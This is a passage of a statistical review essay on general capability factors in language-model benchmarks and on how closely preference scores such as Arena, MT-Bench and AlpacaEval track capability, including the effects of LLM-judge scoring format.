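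Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the general factor has weakened over time. The data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Among the 19 with scores on all five core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer also divided the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks within each period. The first component's share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven models from the next six months, and 64% for four models released after that, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the decline as a general factor giving way to specialization.

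The last figure provides almost no evidence, because random scores for four models on four unrelated tests would still give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one in order of release, keeping the older ones, the share stayed above 90% and ended at 93%. Krakauer warns that the results are provisional because the samples are so small.

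Krakauer also found that after removing the first component from the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them turned negative, and the mean correlation was −0.24. This is partly arithmetic. A model that is above its own general level on some tests has to be below it on others, so with five tests of roughly equal weight, the mean correlation must be close to −0.25 whether or not models specialize. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school mathematics with short programming problems (0.53). There may be two smaller clusters under the general factor, but 19 models are too few to establish them.

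### One number and what it leaves out

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a single capability score for each model. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which gives each language model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

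This is the curve that Arena uses to turn ratings into chances of winning, with benchmarks in place of opponents and an added slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is one unit higher and the slope is 2, it should score 88%. The method is useful because few models have scores on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They could still compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores linked the two models' benchmarks.

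Ho and colleagues started by assuming that capability has one dimension, so the index is not evidence that it does. They say that the assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variance on average. The remaining errors had a pattern, which helps show what one number misses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

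Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar contrast from a principal component analysis. One component was large, and the size of a second was borderline in a parallel analysis. Models score high on the second component if they are "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps also bad at mathematics. Agentic tasks require a model to carry out many steps with tools. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

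A component like this could reflect one company's priorities more than a basic division among abilities. If Anthropic put more effort into images, Claudiness might shrink or change meaning even if the benchmarks stayed the same. But the difference matters to a buyer who needs a model to read diagrams, even if it accounts for little of the variance.

Benchmark categories seem to have weak discriminant validity. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Knowing a benchmark's category therefore does little to predict which other benchmarks it will agree with.

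### How much of the general factor is model size?

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so differences in size could produce a general factor even if the abilities had nothing else in common. Kearns tested this on 4,395 open models with between under 1 billion and over 140 billion parameters. Each had scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects that people swap.

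The mean correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns predicted each score from the model's parameter count and then correlated the prediction errors across tasks, which lowered the mean to 0.48, three quarters of its original value. By the partial correlation formula, this drop implies that size explains about 31% of the variance in a typical task, which is within Kearns' own estimates of 12% to 52%. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total variance. Size is clearly a common cause of the scores, but among models of the same size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on others.

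Kearns makes a different comparison and draws a stronger conclusion: the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale". A standard factor analysis of the 19 tasks gave a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns' own model, which lets parameter count influence the factors, gave three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%.

However, Kearns' model differs from the standard one in two ways. It includes parameter count, and it also uses transformed scores. Leaving out some constants, the transformation is

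transformed score = ln((accuracy − chance) / (1 − accuracy))

where chance is the accuracy of random guessing. On a task with two options, chance is 0.5, so accuracies of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.98 become −1.39, 1.39 and 3.18. The step from 0.90 to 0.98 is now more than half as large as the step from 0.60 to 0.90. The transformation stretches differences near perfect accuracy and near the guessing level, where raw scores bunch together.

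Kearns also fitted a version with the transformation but without parameter count. Its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. The transformation alone produces almost the whole split, since adding parameter count changes only one share, by one percentage point. Zhu first attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to correcting for scale and used it to choose a threshold in advance, but later called that reading mistaken.

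In Kearns' model, too, all three factors rise with parameter count, which accounts for 38% to 55% of their variance. Kearns also let the factors correlate, so a general ability could still underlie all three.

Two other results seem to favor the model that includes parameter count. Its information criteria are better, but this may only mean that parameter count helps predict scores, which nobody disputes. It also predicted hidden tasks with a lower average squared error, 1.156 compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task, Temporal sequences.

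Predictions from parameter count alone had an average squared error of 3.561, more than twice that of either method. If the factors were only proxies for size, parameter count should have predicted the hidden tasks about as well as the factors did. This is good evidence against Kearns' stronger conclusion. However, parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale because developers also vary the amount of training data.

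Developers of the leading commercial models mostly keep parameter counts secret, but researchers can adjust for release date instead. Later models are usually trained with more computing power, but also with better data and methods. Zhu and Krakauer both removed the part of each benchmark score that a straight-line time trend could predict.

| Study | Data | Adjustment | First factor or component before | After |
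|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Parameter count | 62% | 49% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | 90% | 77% |

Zhu's percentages are shares of the common variance and the others are shares of the total variance, so the levels are not comparable across rows. But all three falls are between 12 and 15 points, and the first factor or component remains by far the largest each time. Zhu's estimate is imprecise, with an interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7 points. When Zhu kept only one row per base model, the fall was 24.1 points.

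### Why studies find different numbers of factors

A factor can appear only if several of the tests measure it. Burnell and colleagues found a language modeling factor because four of their tasks measured the ability to predict or recognize ordinary English text. The newer leaderboards have no such tasks, so analyses of them could not have reproduced this factor. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images, partly because few models had scores on it, so the remaining benchmarks could not show the weakness in vision that is part of Claudiness.

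The range of models matters as much as the choice of tests. If two tests each have a loading of 0.9 on the general factor, they correlate at 0.81. Among models whose spread on that factor is only half as wide, the same two tests would correlate at just 0.52, because differences specific to each test would make up more of the variation. Epoch AI makes the same point about models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. A study that includes both GPT-3 and current models will find a stronger general factor than a study of this year's leading models. People who use leaderboards to choose between current models are comparing a narrower range, so the smaller factors matter more to their choice.

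Test ceilings can also weaken correlations. Once most leading models score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences may come mainly from chance or faulty questions. This could explain part of the decline Krakauer reports, because several of the benchmarks were approaching their ceilings by the final period. Very hard tests have the opposite problem. In Zhu's data, most models scored close to zero on a physics benchmark called CritPt, so a few strong models had a large influence on its correlations.

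The number of factors depends on the analyst's rule. Zhu kept one factor using parallel analysis, but an information criterion gave four for the same data. Maimon and colleagues used a different rule on other data and found eight. Sample size also affects parallel analysis. Random data produce smaller eigenvalues when there are more models, so weaker factors can pass the test. This may be one reason Kearns kept five factors with 4,395 models and Zhu kept one with 96.

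A less obvious choice is how to scale the scores. A logistic transformation cut the first factor's share from 72% to 41% in Kearns' data, but a similar transformation raised it from 74.5% to 91.8% in Zhu's. Part of the contrast may come from rotation, which can divide one dominant factor into several correlated factors of similar size. Zhu calculated the shares before rotation, which avoids this division. A percentage for the general factor is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also states how it scaled the scores and whether it calculated the percentage before or after rotation.

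### Is the general factor an ability or a proxy for scale?

The general factor probably reflects both scale and ability. A larger model can learn more from its training, and what it learns may help with many kinds of tasks. Controlling for size or date therefore also removes some of the ability that scale produces. The part of the factor that remains shows that scale is not the whole explanation. Ilić and Gignac's results agree with this. Kearns reports that parameter count accounted for only a quarter of the variance in their general factor, while Zhu reports a correlation of about 0.6 from the same study, which would make it 36%.

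The remainder need not come from a single ability. Krakauer points out that developers train on overlapping internet text and try to raise their models' scores on the same well-known benchmarks. A company that works harder on all the popular benchmarks would raise its models' general factor scores even if each improvement were separate. To distinguish this from a broad ability, researchers need to know how well the general factor predicts performance on tests that developers haven't targeted.

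The evidence on that is limited. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with models' "time horizons", which measure how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%. But part of this agreement arises because newer models have both higher capability estimates and longer time horizons.

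Results from psychological tests adapted for language models are mixed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gave ten models three such tests, covering abstract patterns, working memory and the ability to adapt to changing rules. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but scores on the image version of the pattern test correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the second suggests that models with a high benchmark average may not do well on every new task.

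An average of many benchmarks is a reasonable measure of general capability to compare with preference scores, though it doesn't describe a model completely. One of Zhu's 12 benchmarks, GDPval, resembles a preference score because it rates models through pairwise comparisons of their work on professional tasks. Zhu's three-factor summary of the other benchmarks predicted 88% of the variance in GDPval's ratings, so pairwise judgments can follow general capability closely. However, GDPval's judges compare finished professional work, while Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own prompts.

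## How closely do preference scores follow general capability?

Arena's ratings rise with benchmark scores, and the correlation is very strong across a wide enough range of models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared 53 models and found a correlation of 0.93 between Arena's ratings and Epoch AI's capability index. Other studies found correlations between Arena's ratings and some measure of capability ranging from slightly below zero to 0.86. Most of them compared fewer than 30 models, and some fewer than ten. The choice of models affects the result so much that no single correlation is right for every purpose.

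### The safetywashing argument

Ren, Basart and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that preference scores hardly differ from capability scores. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as progress in safety. If scores on a benchmark labeled "alignment" rise whenever a model gets bigger, a company can report progress on alignment just by training a bigger model.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and took the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. Each model's capability score is the sum of its 12 rescaled results, weighted by that component. The scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, then one of the strongest open models, to −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion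 parameters.

They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. For 21 of the models, they also had an estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They counted three preference scores as measures of alignment: Arena; MT-Bench, in which an LLM judge grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions; and AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

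| Preference score | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.60 | not reported |

Ren and colleagues judged whether these figures were high by comparing them with two others. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 0.815. The 12 capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. MT-Bench's figure is above that average and Arena's is just below it, so they concluded that alignment metrics "are very similar to other capabilities benchmarks". They suggested that "alignment" may be a case of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two constructs differ because their names do.

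With the same method, some other safety benchmarks correlated negatively with capability. The correlation was between −0.28 and −0.43 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It was −0.875 for a test of dangerous biological knowledge, scored so that knowing less counts as safer. About half of the safety benchmarks followed capability closely, so the method does not give every benchmark the high correlation it gave preference scores.

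### A fairer comparison

The average of 0.675 is too low a standard. It describes pairs of single benchmarks, but the figures for Arena and MT-Bench describe a single score against a composite of 12. Averaging raises correlations, so a typical test agrees better with the composite than with another single test. If 12 tests correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, a thirteenth test of the same kind should correlate with their mean at about

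0.675 / √((1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12) = 0.81

Other results in the same paper support this higher standard. The 12 benchmarks correlate with the capability score at 0.83 on average, though this is slightly inflated because each benchmark is part of the score. Ren and colleagues also tested two benchmarks that have answer keys but are not part of the score. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correlated with the capability score at 0.78, and QuALITY, which asks questions about long texts, at 0.89.

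By this standard, MT-Bench still looks like a capability benchmark. Arena and AlpacaEval look less like one. Their correlations are close to that of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, which had the lowest of the 12 at 0.615. Capability accounts for about 39% of the variance in Arena's ranking, compared with 62% for MT-Bench.

Whether that gap is real depends on sampling error. Statisticians usually estimate it with a formula by Ronald Fisher, which first converts the correlation r to

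z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 / √(n − 3) in each direction, where n is the number of models. With 26 models, converting the ends back to correlations gives intervals of 0.31 to 0.81 for Arena and 0.57 to 0.90 for MT-Bench. These intervals are slightly too narrow for rank correlations, and Arena's should be wider still because Ren and colleagues left out the models that Arena hadn't rated.

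The interval for Arena just reaches the 0.81 expected of an ordinary capability benchmark, but it also includes values so low that votes would share only a tenth of their variance with capability. The study shows that Arena's ratings were related to capability in 2024, but it is much weaker evidence that the ratings and capability benchmarks measured the same thing.

### Objections about the choice of models

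In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that such correlations reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmark itself. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety work, so capability and safety could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. The reader added that anyone could deliberately lower a correlation by choosing models with unusually strong safety training.

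A company with a large budget can afford both better pretraining, which raises capability, and more careful work on its model's tone and formatting, which can raise preference scores. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of models from rich and poor developers, and capability and preference scores are unrelated within each group. If the rich developers' models are two within-group standard deviations ahead on both measures, the correlation across the whole sample will still be 0.5.

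One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on both the benchmarks and the models. The author defended them as a practical starting point for finding which safety problems will remain as models get larger, and expected the figures to change with new training methods. The author also thought the method makes most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even for a single model family.

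The published analysis only partly accounted for differences in post-training. It separated chat models from base models, which have had no post-training, but the chat group still combined models from many developers with different post-training. MT-Bench scores correlated with capability at 0.64 among the 27 base models and 0.79 among the 26 chat models, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples this small.

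The author calculated the capability score as a principal component instead of a plain average because a principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that distinguish models well, but suspected that an average would give similar results. That is very likely, since 11 of the 12 benchmarks have correlations with the score between 0.80 and 0.90, so the principal component would weight them similarly.

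Another commenter pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure how much a score changes. A preference score could correlate perfectly with capability and still rise by only a few points between a weak model and a strong one. A company that wanted to advertise a gain would also care about the size of the rise.

### One family in four sizes

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compares four versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Because Meta made all four, differences between companies in budget or taste can't explain the results.

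More than 2,000 paid annotators compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each pair on a seven-point scale. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the ratings into 55 categories, such as coding, writing and safety, and correlated each category with 160 benchmark scores.

Most of the correlations were strongly positive, with two groups of exceptions. Ratings for safety and for prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor. Ratings for open questions and for language assistance, such as making a sentence friendlier, were mostly unrelated to benchmark scores.

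Thousands of prompts make each model's average rating precise, but a correlation across only four models is still uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of −0.45 to nearly 1. The four models also differ mainly in size, which alone could explain most of the correlations.

The small number of models also limits another analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues broke down their table of correlations between benchmarks and ratings and found three underlying dimensions, which they described as a dominant general ability and some subtler patterns. But with four models, any such table has at most three dimensions, because four scores can vary in only three independent ways once their average is subtracted.

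Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from the benchmarks. They fitted a linear formula to three of the four models and tested it on the fourth. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings. However, with about 150 benchmarks and only three models to fit, countless sets of weights would have matched those three perfectly. A curve based on the models' parameter counts might have predicted the fourth model's ratings about as well. The researchers warn against reading too much into the result.

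### Which abilities do voters reward?

Votes may follow some abilities more than others. Maimon and colleagues examined this using the eight factors they had extracted from 60 models' results on 44 tasks. Only 13 of the models had Arena ratings. Across those 13, the mean of a model's eight factor scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with its Arena rating, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.91.

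The plain average of the 44 tasks followed the votes more closely than the mean of the factor scores did, at about 0.86 (0.59 to 0.96). The two summaries weight the tasks differently. The plain average gives more weight to abilities that many tasks require. At least eight tasks load highly on general language understanding and at least eight on long-document comprehension, while some other factors rest on only two or three. The mean of the factor scores weights all eight factors equally, including one that has a strong negative correlation with the votes.

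| Factor | Correlation with Arena | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| Specialized question answering | 0.65 | 0.15 to 0.88 |
| Long-document comprehension | 0.42 | −0.17 to 0.79 |
| Social and ethical judgment | 0.39 | −0.21 to 0.77 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 | −0.31 to 0.73 |
| Instruction following | 0.25 | −0.35 to 0.70 |
| Precision and fidelity | 0.12 | −0.46 to 0.63 |
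| Entailment and bias | −0.81 | −0.94 to −0.47 |

(The intervals come from Fisher's formula.)

Maimon and colleagues conclude that voters reward broad comprehension and confident recall of facts but tend to overlook precision and deep reasoning, which take more effort to check. They think voters notice skills such as reading long documents only when a prompt calls for them. This is plausible, and it would mean that votes reflect some capabilities more than others.

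Thirteen models are too few to establish this, though. Five of the eight intervals include zero, and the intervals for general language understanding and precision overlap widely. Maimon and colleagues give a p-value of 0.041 for long-document comprehension, but a correlation of 0.42 across 13 models has a p-value of about 0.15. Tasks within a factor also differ in how strongly they correlate with Arena. GSM8K, which loads moderately on precision, correlates strongly, while GPQA, the main test of graduate-level reasoning, correlates only weakly.

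Several rows of the table may also reflect the same difference between models, so reading them one at a time can mislead. The analysis made the eight factors uncorrelated across the full set of models, but they must overlap considerably among these 13. The squares of their correlations with Arena add up to 2.06. If the factors were uncorrelated in this group, that sum couldn't exceed 1, because together they couldn't account for more than all of the variance.

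The overlap could matter most for the entailment factor, which has the clearest result. Its main tests cover social bias and judging whether one sentence supports another. The top models on this factor include Falcon-7B-Instruct and two versions of Koala, all small models from 2023. Maimon and colleagues suggest that models with high scores give cautious, rigid answers that voters dislike. But if weak, old models happen to do well on these tests, the factor will correlate negatively with votes even if voters don't mind cautious answers.

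HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents, was the best single predictor of Arena's ratings, with a correlation of 0.97. Maimon and colleagues take this as a sign that votes depend heavily on a narrow style of question answering. The correlation is probably this high partly by luck, since they picked the best of 44 tasks. Even if every task had a true correlation of 0.86 with Arena, the highest of 44 independent estimates, each based on 13 models, would typically be about 0.96.

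They also averaged the scores from a principal component analysis, and that average correlated with Arena at only 0.28. They attribute the low correlation to the method itself, but it could also be because the average gives minor components as much weight as the first one, and each component's sign is arbitrary. Ren and colleagues used only the first component, so the low correlation is not evidence against their capability score.

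### Why the range of models matters

Gringras and Salahshoor used Epoch AI's index to measure how far academic papers on AI lag behind the best available models. To check the index, they compared it with Arena's ratings for the 53 models that had both in April 2026. The correlation was 0.934, with an interval of 0.889 to 0.962, and the Spearman correlation was 0.918.

This is the most precise estimate of the relation so far, and much higher than the 0.62 that Ren and colleagues reported. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The studies used different benchmarks and also covered different models. All 26 models in the earlier study had open weights and dated from 2023 or the first half of 2024. Epoch's index also covers commercial models and two more years of progress, so the 53 models probably differed far more in capability.

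As with pairs of benchmarks, a narrower range of models lowers the correlation. If r is the correlation in the full sample, and the spread of capability in a narrower sample is a fraction u of the original spread, then the new correlation is

u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

This assumes that the relation is a straight line and that ratings scatter around it equally at every level of capability. Starting from 0.934, it gives:

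| Spread of capability compared with the 53 models | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.93 |
| Half | 0.79 |
| A quarter | 0.55 |
| A tenth | 0.25 |

If the earlier models' spread was about 30% as wide, the 0.62 would fit the same underlying relation and would not suggest that votes were less closely related to capability in 2024.

The formula also helps explain why Arena and the benchmarks can disagree about the leading models despite a correlation of 0.93. The index leaves about 13% of the variance in ratings unexplained, so its predictions are typically off by 0.36 standard deviations. If the 53 ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, the typical error would be 36 points. That is slightly more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena in November 2026, so an index could predict ratings well across the whole leaderboard and still be almost no help in ranking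 the top models.

A table in *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a narrower group of models. The paper tests a system in which language models debate each other and a committee of LLM judges picks the winner. To check the results against human votes, the researchers started with nine models from Arena's top 30, choosing the best or latest from each main family. This excluded most of the weak models and the smaller versions of the strong ones.

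| Benchmark | How it scores answers | Spearman correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Average of six tests with fixed answers | −0.15 |
| GPQA | Fixed answers | 0.37 |
| MMLU | Fixed answers | 0.56 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | LLM judge | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge | 0.86 |

The Open LLM Leaderboard, an average of six capability tests, had no positive correlation with votes in this sample. Two reasons are the narrow range and the small sample. With only nine models, the interval for the correlation is −0.16 to 0.89 for MMLU and −0.74 to 0.57 for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

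Some rows are probably based on even fewer models. A rank correlation can take only certain values for a given number of models, and several of these figures are impossible for nine models without ties. MT-Bench's figure, 82.86% before rounding, is possible with six models, and AlpacaEval's 82.14% is possible with seven.

A narrow range of capability can't by itself explain why LLM-judged benchmarks agree with Arena much better than fixed-answer tests do. If capability were the only thing that both LLM judges and voters responded to, narrowing the range would weaken their agreement too. They may both respond to something else that still differs between models of similar capability. Arena-Hard also takes its prompts from Arena, so the two have the same kinds of questions as well as similar ways of choosing between answers.

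### Several preference scores at once

None of these studies estimated the correlation between a preference factor and a capability factor. Schaeffer and colleagues had the most human ratings, but they covered only four models, which is far too few for a factor analysis. Ren and colleagues had three preference scores and 12 benchmarks, but compared each preference score with capability separately.

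If capability were the only thing the preference scores had in common, Arena would correlate with MT-Bench at roughly 0.49 (0.62 × 0.79) and with AlpacaEval at roughly 0.37 (0.62 × 0.60).

The correlations in Zhao and colleagues' table are far higher, at 0.83 and 0.82, even though a narrower range of models should have made them lower. This suggests that preference scores share something beyond general capability, but the evidence is weak. The two studies used different models and different versions of AlpacaEval, and with so few models, an observed correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true one below 0.49. The calculation also doesn't show whether the scores share a second construct or only a bias.

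## Do scores agree because of what they measure or how they are scored?

Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval agree with Arena's votes more closely than capability alone would predict. All three use LLM judges, while most capability benchmarks use answer keys, so the scoring method could explain part of the agreement. Testing this requires some benchmarks that measure the same thing but are scored differently, and others that are scored the same way but measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far, covering 53 language models and 56 benchmarks. None of the 56 is a chat preference benchmark, so the results apply to preference scores only by analogy.

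### Sorting benchmarks by concept

The collection included 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues looked up what each benchmark's creators said it measured, and gave benchmarks with similar descriptions the same label, or "assigned concept". For example, one test's creators wrote of "safety discrimination capabilities" and another's wrote of a "content safety dataset", so both tests got the label "safety detection". There were four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

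They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best model hardly beat the median one, and four on which scores depended too much on whether a model used the expected answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the models. If the labels are meaningful, benchmarks with the same label should correlate more strongly than benchmarks with different labels.

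For 37 benchmarks, they also had right-or-wrong results for each item, which allowed a finer test. They used a standard formula from educational testing, the Bradley-Terry curve with a trait of the language model in place of its strength and an item's difficulty in place of the opponent's strength. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula twice to 80% of the results, once with a single trait per language model for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each. They then predicted the remaining 20% and measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the formula assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. If separate traits barely improve the AUC, one trait describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

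| Benchmarks compared | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Knowledge with reasoning | 0.011 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Ethics with capability | 0.012 |
| Safety tests with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two reasoning tests differ from each other slightly more than a reasoning test differs from a knowledge test, so the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" do not mark separate abilities. The rankings also support this conclusion. Apart from summarization, capability tests with different labels correlate as highly as those with the same label. A dominant general capability factor would produce this pattern.

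Safety labels have the opposite problem. The average correlation between tests with the same label is 0.29 lower for safety than for capability, and many pairs of refusal, bias or safety detection tests correlate near or below zero. A concept like bias may have several parts that need not correlate, and benchmark creators often describe it too vaguely for anyone to tell a bad test from one that uses a different definition. Desai and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the tests are badly made.

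Some safety tests seem to measure capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can miss this because of prejudice or poor reasoning. BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15. Across tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior, though, the average correlation with capability tests is only 0.04 higher than with tests of other safety concepts, ignoring whether the correlations are positive or negative. The scoring rule can also change what a test measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions about dangerous knowledge, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer, so its score is a poor measure of what it knows.

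Refusal and over-refusal are the clearest case of two separate concepts. Models that do well on refusal tests tend to do badly on over-refusal tests, which check whether a model wrongly turns down safe requests (the average correlation is −0.42). The large gain in AUC may overstate the separation, because the formula assumes that more of a trait raises scores on both tests. A single tendency to refuse, which helps on one test and hurts on the other, would also look like two traits unless the analyst reversed one set of scores. Desai and colleagues mention reversing scores only for privacy and unsafe behavior.

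### Does shared format matter more than shared concept?

A first check for method effects used bias benchmarks that score race and gender separately. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks. If the scores measured racial bias and gender bias, scores for the same type of bias should have agreed more.

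Desai and colleagues then compared the effects of concept and scoring format in a regression. They took the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, because each of these concepts has tests in more than one format. For every pair of tests, they recorded the correlation between the two rankings, whether the tests shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The regression estimates how much each kind of similarity adds to the correlation when the other stays the same:

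correlation = constant + b₁ × same concept + b₂ × same format + error

Each test appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and ordinary margins of error would be too narrow. A Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling the tests' labels many times and checking how often the shuffled data produce a coefficient at least as large as the real one.

When tests were divided into three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by an LLM judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, both statistically significant. When they were divided only by whether an LLM judge did the grading, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. On this evidence, two tests resemble each other mainly because both or neither use an LLM judge.

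### Why the format result is hard to interpret

The paper lists 20 tests in its regression: ten of refusal, eight of reasoning and two of comprehension. LLM judges grade nine of the refusal tests and none of the others. Among the 190 possible pairs of tests, those that measure the same concept are usually scored the same way.

| | Same format (judge or no judge) | Different format |
|---|---|---|
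| Same concept | 65 pairs | 9 pairs |
| Different concept | 26 pairs | 90 pairs |

Only the 35 pairs that share a concept or a format, but not both, can separate the two effects. All nine pairs that share only a concept include the same multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench. Of the 26 pairs that share only a format, 16 combine reasoning with comprehension, which the correlations barely distinguish. The finding that concept has no positive effect therefore depends heavily on one unusual refusal test and on two capability labels that hardly differ.

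Another problem, which Desai and colleagues name as a limit of their analysis, is that they did not remove the general capability factor before comparing concepts. It could therefore hide a real difference between knowledge and reasoning. It probably also inflates the format coefficient. In 55 of the 91 pairs with the same format, neither test uses an LLM judge, and nearly all of these are pairs of capability tests, whose scores would correlate through general capability whatever their format. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the first principal component from every score in future work.

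Over-refusal tests are evidence that a shared LLM judge does not always make scores agree. Desai and colleagues left these three tests out of the regression, but LLM judges grade them too. In the main analysis, Qwen3-30B graded all three and five of the refusal tests. Including the over-refusal tests would have added 27 pairs in which both tests use an LLM judge but the rankings tend to disagree. The judge could still be responsible for some of this disagreement. If it mistakes cautious wording for refusal, a cautiously worded model will score higher on refusal tests and lower on over-refusal tests.

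The format result doesn't depend on a single judge model. The nine judged refusal tests use five different judge models, and regrading four of the datasets with Llama 3.3 70B left the gap between the two coefficients at 0.58. The gap was larger among models released since October 2024 (0.84) than among older ones (0.43). But none of these checks separates the effect of LLM grading from the effect of testing refusals.

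These judges also decide whether a single answer is a refusal, while judges on chat benchmarks usually choose the better of two answers. The regression is a good reason to suspect that chat benchmarks have their own judge factor, but whether they do depends on how judges behave when comparing answers.

### How a judge's bias could become a factor

A bias creates a factor only if it favors the same language models on many benchmarks. Position bias usually doesn't. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first in a share p of its comparisons, regardless of content. If every model appears first half the time, a model that deserves to win a share w of its comparisons will win

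(1 − p) × w + p / 2

With p at 0.2, a win rate that should be 70% becomes 66%, and one that should be 40% becomes 42%. All win rates move toward 50%, but the ranking stays the same. Position bias has also become much weaker. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how many more verdicts changed when the order of two answers was swapped than when the judge saw the same prompt again. The difference was 37 and 21 per 100 for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 per 100 for five judges from 2026.

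Answer length can make scores agree more closely, because a model that writes long answers on one benchmark usually does so on the next. Suppose two LLM-judged benchmarks each have a loading of 0.7 on capability and 0.5 on an unrelated tendency to write at length. The benchmarks will correlate at 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, while capability alone would give 0.49. An analyst would find a second factor and might well call it "preference", even though it reflects length.

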